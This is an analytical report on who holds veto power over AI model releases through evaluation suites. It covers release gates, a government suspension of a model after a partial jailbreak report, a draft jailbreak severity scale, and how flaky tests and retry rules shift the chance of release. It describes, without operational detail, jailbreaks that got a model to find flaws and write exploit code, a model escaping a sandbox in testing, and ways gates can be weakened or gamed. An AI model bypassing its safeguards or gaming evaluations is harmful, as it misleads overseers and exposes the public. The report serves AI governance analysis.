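# Who should hold veto power over AI model releases through evaluation suites

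## How a test becomes a power to stop a release

An evaluation of an AI model tests what the model can do or how it behaves, and scores the result. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes evaluations as "structured tests of model capabilities in a given domain", which the testers then analyse. Developers group these tests into evaluation suites and run them for everyday purposes such as comparing two versions of a model, and most of the tests cannot stop a release.

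Test results can block a release when a company or government adopts a release gate, a rule that a developer may not release a model, or must withdraw it, unless the model achieves stated test results. The people who write and score the tests then have some say over whether anyone can use the model, and a few of them may each hold a veto, the power to stop a release alone.

### Two tests, and several kinds of release

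The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes two stages in which developers of the most capable ("frontier") models typically look for danger. They first test whether the model has a dangerous capability, such as substantially helping someone develop a biological weapon. If it does, they add safeguards and test whether those work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, provides an example of each stage.

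OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested its model Astra for a dangerous capability, hacking. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts then tested it on a hardened browser, where it broke out of the protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A threshold is the score or finding that separates a pass from a failure. A model crosses this one if, for example,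 it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety testing, describes a fixed test of safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Attacker models wrote the prompts, under instructions to get past earlier OpenAI models. The score is the share of prompts that the tested model refuses. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra could not have learned that attacker's habits there. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Part of a gap like that comes from the test's design, because the prompts were written to get past older models.

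OpenAI released Astra even though the model had crossed the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rulebook for severe risks. Under the framework, crossing that threshold meant OpenAI needed safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, during development as well as before release. OpenAI delayed parts of the work by several weeks, strengthened the protections and judged them sufficient before releasing the model. The capability test therefore determined how much protection OpenAI had to provide, while the decision to release depended on the safeguard tests and on someone's judgment of what "sufficiently" means.

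Release comes in degrees too. A developer can give a model to a few chosen users, open it to the public through an app or a programming interface (an API), or publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and alter it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, reduce the difference to one multiplication:

E[H_r] = s_r × E[H]

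E[H] is the model's expected extra harm over a year of public API access, and s_r is the exposure factor for release type r. The factor is 1 for public API access and below 1 for restricted access. It can exceed 1 for open weights, because users can copy the model, retrain it and strip out its safety layers. Anterola and colleagues say the factors are illustrative guesses, but the formula shows how the same model can be too dangerous for one kind of release and acceptable for another.

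Developers already make separate release decisions for different groups of users, so anyone who claims a veto over "the release" has to say which release they mean. Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has classifiers that detect hacking requests and hand them to an older model. Claude Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, does not have that protection. OpenAI opened Astra's advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers first. It had also run what it calls "blocking alignment evaluations" before allowing wider use by its own staff, so a test can stop a model well before any customer sees it.

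### Six steps, six ways to stop the same model

Stopping a release through a test takes six steps. Someone writes the test, someone admits it to the suite, someone sets the threshold, and someone runs the test and scores it. A rule then combines the results, and someone acts on the outcome or overrides it, either by releasing a model that failed or by stopping one that passed.

A hypothetical company has a jailbreak test of 200 prompts: 100 about hacking, 60 about biology and 40 about violence. A model must refuse at least 90% of them to pass the release gate. The new model refuses 98 of the hacking prompts, 52 of the biology prompts and 34 of the violence prompts, for a total of 184, or 92%. It passes, but any one of six people could still have stopped its release.

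| Step | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Swaps ten prompts that the model refuses for ten that it answers | 174 of 200, or 87%: fail |
| Admitting | Adds another required test, on a hazard the suite had ignored | The model fails the new test |
| Setting the threshold | Raises the bar from 90% to 95% | 92% is now a fail |
| Running and scoring | Counts eight refusals that contained a useful hint as answers | 176 of 200, or 88%: fail |
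| Combining | Requires 90% in each subject instead of overall | Biology, at 87%, and violence, at 85%, fail |
| Acting | Holds the model back despite the pass | No release |

The model is the same in every row, and no one has to be acting in bad faith. The harder prompts may be more realistic, and a refusal that includes a useful hint may be a dangerous answer.

The six positions are not equally strong, and the test author's may be the weakest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over a test's design from authority over the computers, funding and model access needed to run it. It also divides design into setting the framework (what counts as harm and how to score it) and contributing content within someone else's framework. An author who only contributes content can supply a hard question but has no control over whether it counts.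 In a 2025 joint exercise between national AI safety institutes, for example, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model.

Scoring deserves more attention than it gets, because whoever chooses the grader for a release gate also chooses which faults the gate will detect. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a working release gate for business systems that answer questions from a company's documents. AI models do part of the grading, so Zeloni and colleagues tested how well these models spotted answers that the documents did not support. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a cheap grader scored 0.603 and a stronger one 0.783. The cheap grader's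 output was flawless in form, so a check of its format would not have revealed the poor grading.

Evaluators also need enough time and access to test a model well. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Short or shallow testing can overlook a dangerous capability or exaggerate one. When a test can stop a release, the first error becomes a missed hazard (a model with a dangerous fault is released) and the second becomes a false block (a model without the fault is held back).

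The developer's executives usually take the last step. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews safeguards and recommends approval, more testing or stronger protection, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), left the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who would then share it with the board. If executives can override any result, nobody at the five earlier steps can stop a release the executives insist on.

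Their discretion also grows as tests become less informative. A September 2026 review on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, complains that Anthropic's tests for its upper danger thresholds have become "largely vibe checks" because the models keep getting top marks on the formal ones. The phrase is harsh, since Anthropic also runs red-teaming (staged attacks on the model) and trials of how much the model helps people. But once a formal test no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones, whoever interprets the remaining evidence in effect sets the threshold.

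### Blocking or advisory, formal or de facto

Failing a blocking test is enough to stop a release, while the result of an advisory test only informs the decision-maker. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI agents, makes much the same distinction between mandatory gates and the diagnostic metrics developers use for debugging.

The gate that Zeloni and colleagues built shows how little separates the two in practice. A settings file assigns each measure one of three modes: observe, review or block. A failure in observe mode goes into the report and changes nothing. In review mode it sends the case to a human, and in block mode a single failure stops the whole version. Missing evidence never counts as a pass. A measure that relies on an AI grader normally starts in review mode and moves up to block only after the grader has agreed well enough with human labels.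 Some failures, such as leaked personal data, block regardless of the setting, which protects against a careless or convenient edit. For everything else, whoever edits the file can give a test a veto or take it away without touching the test. (How the rule for combining results spreads that power around is a matter of arithmetic, and comes next but one.)

Outside testing of frontier models is mostly advisory. The Frontier Model Forum holds that third-party assessments can complement a developer's internal processes but "do not replace" them. According to a framework posted by METR (2025), a nonprofit evaluator, independent external assessment "may inform decisions".

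People as well as tests can have a veto over a release, either formally, because a rule grants it, or de facto, because others act as if one did. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no formal veto. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. If leadership never released a model against the group's advice, the group would have a de facto veto. Outsiders would struggle to tell, because the best evidence would come from cases where executives badly wanted to release a model and the group said no, and companies have little reason to publicise those.

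*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) compares nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls, and concludes that authority must be binding and that voluntary frameworks "consistently fail to constrain motivated actors". That seems right about developers set on releasing, but it leaves out those who fear a scandal, a lawsuit or the loss of a customer. An unwelcome finding can strongly influence their decisions even when no rule requires them to act on it. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 began with one outside report.

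### Veto players

Political scientists call an actor in such a position a veto player, which George Tsebelis defined in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) as an individual or collective actor who must agree before the status quo can change. His *Veto Players* (2002) distinguished institutional veto players, whom a constitution names (the US president, the House and the Senate), from partisan ones, such as the parties in a governing coalition, whose power comes from the political situation. This distinction is a loose but useful match for the one between formal and de facto vetoes. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied Tsebelis's concept to AI by treating the AI community as a veto player, although no rule gave it a vote.

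Tsebelis argued that large changes become harder as veto players multiply, as their views move apart and as each becomes more united internally. Before a model is released, the status quo is that nobody outside the laboratory has it, so every extra veto player makes release less likely, whether or not the model is safe. Once the model is on sale, the status quo is that it stays available. If withdrawal then needs the agreement of the developer, a regulator and an evaluator, any one of them can keep a dangerous model on the market. Similarly, requiring many people to approve every change to the evaluation suite will preserve bad tests along with good ones. Tsebelis declined to say whether stability is desirable in general, because that depends on whether one likes the status quo, and the same caution applies to release gates.

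He also described agenda setters, who make "take it or leave it" proposals to the other veto players and so can choose the outcome they like best from those the other players would accept. The developer is normally the agenda setter in a release gate, because it decides which model to submit, when, with which safeguards and for what kind of access. An evaluator that can only answer yes or no may end up approving the least protection it will accept.

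### The power to let a model through

People can also use each step in the table to keep a test from stopping a release. An author can write easy prompts, a scorer can be generous, and whoever controls admission can leave a test out. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The previous version had put off setting one, and the new version dropped the category. Anthropic still runs cyber evaluations, but they are advisory under that policy because it doesn't commit Anthropic to adding safeguards, whatever the results.

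In its April 2025 framework revision, OpenAI similarly stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Such a clause lets a competitor loosen the threshold without anyone's approval.

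Thresholds can also differ in what they measure. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much extra harm a model would cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the same model could cross OpenAI's "High" line without reaching Google DeepMind's.

It is harder for one party acting alone to let a faulty model through than to block a release, because another test may catch the fault. Letting a faulty model through is also much harder to notice. A blocked release leaves a failed result that the developer will want explained, while a test left out of the suite leaves no result. A gate designed only to prevent unfair vetoes could therefore approve almost anything, and one designed only to prevent omissions could give a veto to everyone who proposes a test. The problem is how to divide the power to block a model from the power to let it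 through, and who should hold each.

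## How one outside report took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, a report by Amazon researchers led the US government to force Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5, off the market. No earlier test had blocked its release. The test in the report was not part of any evaluation suite, and nobody had agreed beforehand what result would count as a failure.

### Three days on sale

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. None of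 them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour at once.

The Amazon researchers used prompts that got past only part of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials on Friday, June 12, as Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS NewsHour.

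The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that officials called Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to pull the models over a national security concern they did not define. Anthropic asked what the concern was. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. that day.

The directive was an export control, which restricts foreigners' and foreign countries' access to a technology. It did not order Anthropic to withdraw the models from Americans. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a special licence to distribute the models "to all destinations worldwide" or to share them with anyone who was not a US citizen, including green-card holders and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable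 way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. This gave the government a de facto veto over the whole release, although its formal power covered only exports.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1. The research firm Gartner described the suspension as the first time a government had blocked an AI model customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

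Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary review of new models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Yet when the controls ended, Lutnick implied that the government did have the power to approve models. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quoted him as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

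Amazon, in effect, wrote the test, ran it and scored it. The administration accepted the result as evidence, decided what counted as failing and acted on it, apparently all in one afternoon. The Commerce Department had already reviewed and tested Fable 5 without finding significant concerns, according to people the New York Times described as briefed on the discussions. The administration never explained why Amazon's finding outweighed its own department's work, though a later finding can reveal what earlier testers missed.

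### What the finding showed

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the White House. Most of the public technical record therefore comes from Anthropic, which badly wanted its product back online and had confidentially filed for a stock market listing that month. Its claims deserve some skepticism but not dismissal, since other people could check several of them.

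The company's main argument was that weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tried the single exploit demonstration on eight other models, down to its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced it. If that is right, an attacker who used the bypass gained nothing beyond what models already on sale could provide.

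People with no obvious reason to help Anthropic made similar judgments. Several administration officials told the New York Times that an Amazon document on the problem was misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen the research, said, "It's not a jailbreak." The comparison is therefore probably sound for the examples in the report, but it doesn't show what the technique would have produced on harder targets, which is what a worried official would want to know.

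Anthropic's account also has a weakness. Its June 12 statement mentioned only the discovery of minor, already known flaws. The June 30 version mentioned the exploit code but still concluded that the bypass "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work". Anthropic later published a list of what Fable's safeguards should stop that includes automatic exploit generation. Although demonstration code for a simple flaw may well be routine for defenders, the safeguards seem to have let through something that, by the company's own list, they should have stopped.

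The administration's case is harder to reconstruct. CyberScoop reported that the Amazon findings convinced officials that jailbreaks giving the public dangerous hacking capabilities were imminent. That concern is a stronger argument than anything in the finding itself. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled humans, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. An official could reasonably think that any gap in those safeguards matters, even if it has exposed little so far.

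Anthropic based its reply on how it designed Fable's safeguards. The company deliberately sets the model's classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to block many requests that are probably harmless, creating a "safety margin" around the dangerous material. A minor jailbreak gets through only to that margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor. The two sides could agree on every fact about the bypass and still disagree about whether a minor jailbreak predicts a more serious one.

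The two sides disagreed on some of the facts. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently left his post as the administration's AI czar, wrote on June 13 that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem after a "highly credible trusted partner" came forward with research. "Dario refused," he wrote. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed this and said Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns. Both accounts are weak evidence, because Sacks was passing on what others had told him and the denial is anonymous. They may also describe the same call. If officials demanded a withdrawal within 90 minutes and Anthropic asked for details first, officials could honestly remember a refusal and Anthropic a willingness to talk.

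The Pentagon was also already in a dispute with Anthropic. It had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the day after the directive, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that every passing day vindicated that decision. Other officials were meanwhile trying to settle the dispute and arrange a contract between Anthropic and the National Security Agency. Because the directive gave no reasons, sincere alarm and a grudge explain it equally well.

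### Amazon's interests

Amazon was not a neutral tester. It has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, it sells access to Claude through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, and it develops AI models that compete with Claude. It was also one of the Glasswing partners.

These interests conflict. As a rival, Amazon gains when Anthropic's best model goes offline. As an investor it stands to lose, especially shortly before a listing, and as a reseller it can't sell the model until it returns. A company that hosts a model for its own customers also has an ordinary reason to test it, and would look very bad if it had failed to report a fault that someone later exploited. Amazon's interests therefore don't reveal whether it would exaggerate a finding, play it down or report it accurately.

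The conduct of other companies doesn't settle the matter either. Several technology firms spoke to the White House about security, although people familiar with the talks called Jassy's message the most influential. Executives from Google, which also competes with Anthropic, were among more than a hundred who asked the government to lift the ban. They may have believed the model was safe, or they may have worried that their own companies would receive a similar letter.

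So the evidence does not prove that Amazon was trying to hurt a competitor. Malice could explain officials' complaint that its document was misleading, but so could a research team's failure to run the same prompts on other models. Before the government acts on a report from a company with such a large conflict of interest, someone without a stake in the outcome should repeat the test and also run it on comparable models. On Anthropic's account, that comparison would have led to a considerably different assessment.

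### The fix and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information too limited to help an attacker.

The figure measures performance against one known technique, which is the easiest kind of test for a developer to pass after the fact. It is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle the next technique. The fix also makes the classifier flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic published no rate for these false alarms. Fable's safety margin was already the widest the company had used, and users had complained about it before the suspension. The fix therefore made the model less useful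 to defenders in order to withhold something that, if Anthropic's comparison holds, they could get from several other models.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, examined the old and new safeguards. Its researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", in the words of Anthropic's announcement. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, its testing can't explain why the model was considered too dangerous on June 12 but acceptable on June 30. The visible change was that Amazon's technique mostly stopped working.

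On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also announced commitments to the government, including earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government evaluators, computing power for government testing, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Anthropic presented these as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, not as a condition of restoring Fable. But a developer whose model is blocked has little leverage, and a government that can lift the block at its discretion can ask for more than a fix to the problem that prompted it.

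Security teams bore much of the harm from the suspension. Anthropic had opened an earlier Mythos model to more than 150 organisations that month, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, on the shrinking time defenders have to prepare before attackers catch up. Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut off their supplier overnight. A cyber lawyer who spoke to Bloomberg Government anonymously worried about developers. Anthropic had volunteered for government testing and gained no protection from it, so other companies may reasonably question whether to volunteer.

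### A severity score for jailbreaks

In June there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic proposed one when Fable 5 returned, and has worked on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores.

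| Axis | What raises the score | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond tools they already have | Zero, if weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Above zero, because it found more than one flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | A working attack takes little effort or skill | Unclear, since Anthropic gave no count of attempts |
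| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the technique | Low while the report was confidential, higher as descriptions spread |

A finding that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, the lowest level, regardless of the other three axes. On Anthropic's evidence, the finding that took Fable 5 offline is therefore CJS-0. That result is unsurprising, since Anthropic drafted the scale during the dispute. But the underlying idea is sensible, because a bypass that unlocks only what anyone can get elsewhere adds little danger.

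The score then depends almost entirely on what the assessor compares the model with, so whoever picks the comparison models largely controls the threshold. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour would score zero. By the same logic, each time a developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, it adds to the tools attackers already have and so lowers the scores of jailbreaks in other developers' models.

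Under the draft, the sum of the four scores sets a minimum severity level. An assessor may raise the level, for instance if the jailbreak exposes a critical new flaw in common software or if no quick repair exists, but may never lower it. This guards against a developer understating its own problem. It also allows whoever has the power to raise the level to rate a trivial finding as serious, and the draft does not settle who that is. The draft sets no threshold for releasing a model or for a government to withdraw one, because Anthropic intends the scale to guide how fast developers respond.

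The proposal has since moved from one company to the industry. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says it is based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating, based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026). The forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, so companies are writing the scale that would be used to score their own models.

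Anthropic also opened a channel for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises its openness. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and can warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity.

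It is unknown whether the government will use any such score. In August, the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but chose not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

### Would the same standard stop everyone?

Anthropic objected to the standard behind the directive, not to government vetoes as such. The company supports a power to block unsafe models through a statutory process, and Amodei had called for mandatory third-party testing two days before the directive, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic argued that if one narrow potential jailbreak were enough for a recall, that standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" by every frontier developer.

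For a rule that strict, later evidence mostly supports Anthropic. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For help with chemical weapons, it was 5.7% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both new in November 2026. Even at 1.4%, fifty attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one success if they were independent, and a zero-tolerance rule doesn't allow any.

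A less strict rule would not block every model. In July the nonprofit FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up. Fable had its new classifier by then, so the result doesn't vindicate the June version. But it shows that a release rule based on the cost of a reliable jailbreak could distinguish between models. Anthropic's argument defeats a rule against any bypass, but not a rule like this one.

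The government may also have had a narrower standard in mind, under which a small bypass matters only if the model is as capable as Mythos. That would explain why GPT-5.5 stayed on sale although officials knew it could do what Amazon had shown. This standard would have exempted most models in June, but fewer each month as other developers caught up. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached Mythos's level in September, and its safeguards also let some jailbreak prompts through. OpenAI released it anyway, so the government had either dropped the June standard over the summer or been applying a different one all along.

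## How the pass rule hands out veto power

In June, one bad finding was enough to take Claude Fable 5 off the market. If a model must pass every test in its evaluation suite before release, a single failure can likewise block it, so whoever writes a test has a veto. Tests also sometimes fail a sound model by mistake, so a release can be blocked by chance.

### The arithmetic of passing everything

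Suppose a suite has n blocking tests, and each wrongly fails a sound model with probability a. The model passes any one test with probability 1 − a. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake on one test makes a mistake on another no more or less likely, these probabilities multiply. The chance of passing all n tests is then:

(1 − a)^n

If each of 200 tests wrongly fails a sound model 1% of the time, the model has a 13.4% chance of release. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the chance to 81.9%. To hold false blocks to 5% overall, each test can err only about 0.026% of the time, or once in roughly 3,900 tries. Confirming that a test is that reliable would take thousands of trials on models already known to be sound.

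Every extra test lowers the chance of release, so test authors acting in good faith can together build a suite that almost no model passes. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, proves more generally that as a suite of this kind grows, the models that pass become ever more trustworthy, but the share of sound models that pass falls towards zero.

### When tests err together

If all 200 tests always erred together, they would act as a single test, and a sound model would pass 99% of the time. Real suites fall between this case and full independence, because similar tests tend to wrongly fail the same sound models and miss the same flaws. Pollanen represents this with a hidden factor that raises or lowers a model's results on all tests together. With 20 tests that each wrongly fail 5% of sound models, 35.8% of sound models pass them all if the errors are independent, and 55.5%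 pass if the underlying scores have a correlation of 0.3.

Correlation between tests reduces false blocks but increases missed hazards. In Pollanen's example, each test misses a faulty model 30% of the time. Twenty independent tests would let through fewer than four faulty models in 100 billion, while twenty tests with a correlation of 0.3 would let through about one in a thousand. A developer can compensate by adding tests, but ensuring that 99% of released models are sound takes 8 independent tests, 74 at a correlation of 0.3, and 5,182 at 0.5. The largest of these suites also rejects more than nine in ten sound models.

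These calculations are for a developer screening hundreds of training checkpoints, with 100 faulty candidates for each sound one. A company that submits a single finished model should face better odds, but near-copies of one test will still add much less protection than one would expect from their number.

### Flaky tests at software companies

Software companies have long required tests to pass before a release, and several have measured how often those tests give misleading results. Engineers call a test flaky if it both passes and fails on the same code. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that every test for a project at Google had to pass before release. About 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result, and almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. An average project had about 1,000 tests, so Micco expected around 15 of them to fail because of flakiness.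 If those failures were independent, the chance of all the tests passing would be below one in three million. Google still released software because its developers reran, set aside or dismissed the failures.

Rates of flaky failures elsewhere vary widely. GitHub's *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* (2020) reports that 1 in 11 code changes had at least one build (an automated assembly and test of the software) that failed because of a flaky test. In *A Study on the Lifecycle of Flaky Tests*, Lam, Muşlu and colleagues found that flaky failures affected 0.4% of builds in one Microsoft project and 35.7% in another. Atlassian's *Taming Test Flakiness* attributes up to 21% of failures in the main build of one part of Jira to flaky tests. In another part, reruns wasted over 150,000 hours of developer time a year.

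Flaky tests also tend to fail together. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,000 runs of the test suites of 24 Java projects. Three quarters of the flaky tests failed in clusters, averaging 13.5 tests each, mainly because of network problems and unstable external services. One bad connection can therefore cause a dozen failures that look independent.

Frequent false alarms make people more likely to dismiss real ones. About 84% of the changes from pass to fail at Google involved a flaky test, and Micco says developers sometimes dismissed a failure as flaky and later discovered that the code was broken. Even when the rule is that every test must pass, somebody can end up deciding which failures count.

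### Reruns and retries

The usual fix is to rerun a failed test. If a test wrongly fails a sound model 1% of the time at random, it does so twice in a row only 0.01% of the time. If a test had to fail twice to block a release, a sound model's chance of passing 200 such tests would rise from 13.4% to 98%. The software company SAP reruns each failed test of its HANA database three times (Berndt, Bach and Baltes, 2026, *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*).

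An independent rerun helps against random error but not against a wrong answer key, because a sound model will fail every time. GitHub gives the example of a test that fails because it is a leap year and will fail again two minutes later. GitHub's older methods, which retried failed tests and compared repeat builds, identified only 25% of flaky failures. It reached 90% by retrying under different conditions: once in the same process, once with the clock moved forward and once on a different machine. For an AI evaluation, the equivalent might be a different grader, reworded prompts or another laboratory's equipment.

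Repeatable errors can also favour the model. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a benchmark on which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Rerunning those tasks would have produced the same undeserved passes. Adding graders might not help either, because graders who all see the same distorted evidence can agree on a wrong answer.

Letting the developer retry weakens the gate. Suppose a faulty model passes a test in 20% of runs. If the developer may try five times and keep the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule of this type in the Chromium browser project, which reruns a failed test up to five times and clears it after one pass. That is defensible for a web page that should load the same way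 each time, but an AI model that helps with a weapon in only some of its runs still has the fault. Under Chromium's rule, the model would pass and the test would be marked as flaky.

Setting the number of runs beforehand and counting them all is safer. If the model must pass at least three runs out of five, the same faulty model passes 5.8% of the time. A test with a 1% random error rate would wrongly fail a sound model about once in 100,000 five-run evaluations. Even this rule is too lenient if one dangerous answer in five is unacceptable. The evaluator should then measure the rate of dangerous answers over many runs and set a limit on that rate.

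Removing flaky tests can also remove warnings of persistent failures. In the 10,000 Chromium builds that Haben and colleagues studied, about 1.83 million failures went away on a rerun and 17,171 persisted. Of the 2,415 builds with persistent failures, 1,766 had them only in tests that were flaky in other builds. A team that had deleted every flaky test would have had no warning about those 1,766 builds.

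Anyone allowed to declare a test flaky can take away its author's veto, and it may be hard to check whether they are right. Lam and colleagues reran 637 flaky tests 500 times each and got both a pass and a failure from only 119 of them, so a developer who correctly blames a failure on chance may be unable to prove it. Microsoft's system suppresses a flaky test's failures for only 30 days by default, which limits the damage from a mistaken label.

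### How much AI results vary between runs

Some variation in scores comes from the testing equipment and some from the AI model itself, which chooses its words partly at random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero. One agent's ten scores ran from 21.4% to 26.4%, so it would have passed a 24% threshold on some runs and failed on others.

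The retry rule affects the result even more than luck in a single run. Another agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts and 15.5% in all five. A cautious test for a dangerous capability counts any success, because an attacker can also try five times. If the test measures whether safeguards hold, caution means requiring them to hold every time. A developer who can choose the rule after seeing the results could make the same model look safe or dangerous.

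Bjarnason and colleagues used open-weight models well behind today's leaders, and the strongest agent they tested was more consistent than the others. But newer models still vary a lot on hard tasks. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation problems, an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 107 tasks three times with the same setup. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 all three times.

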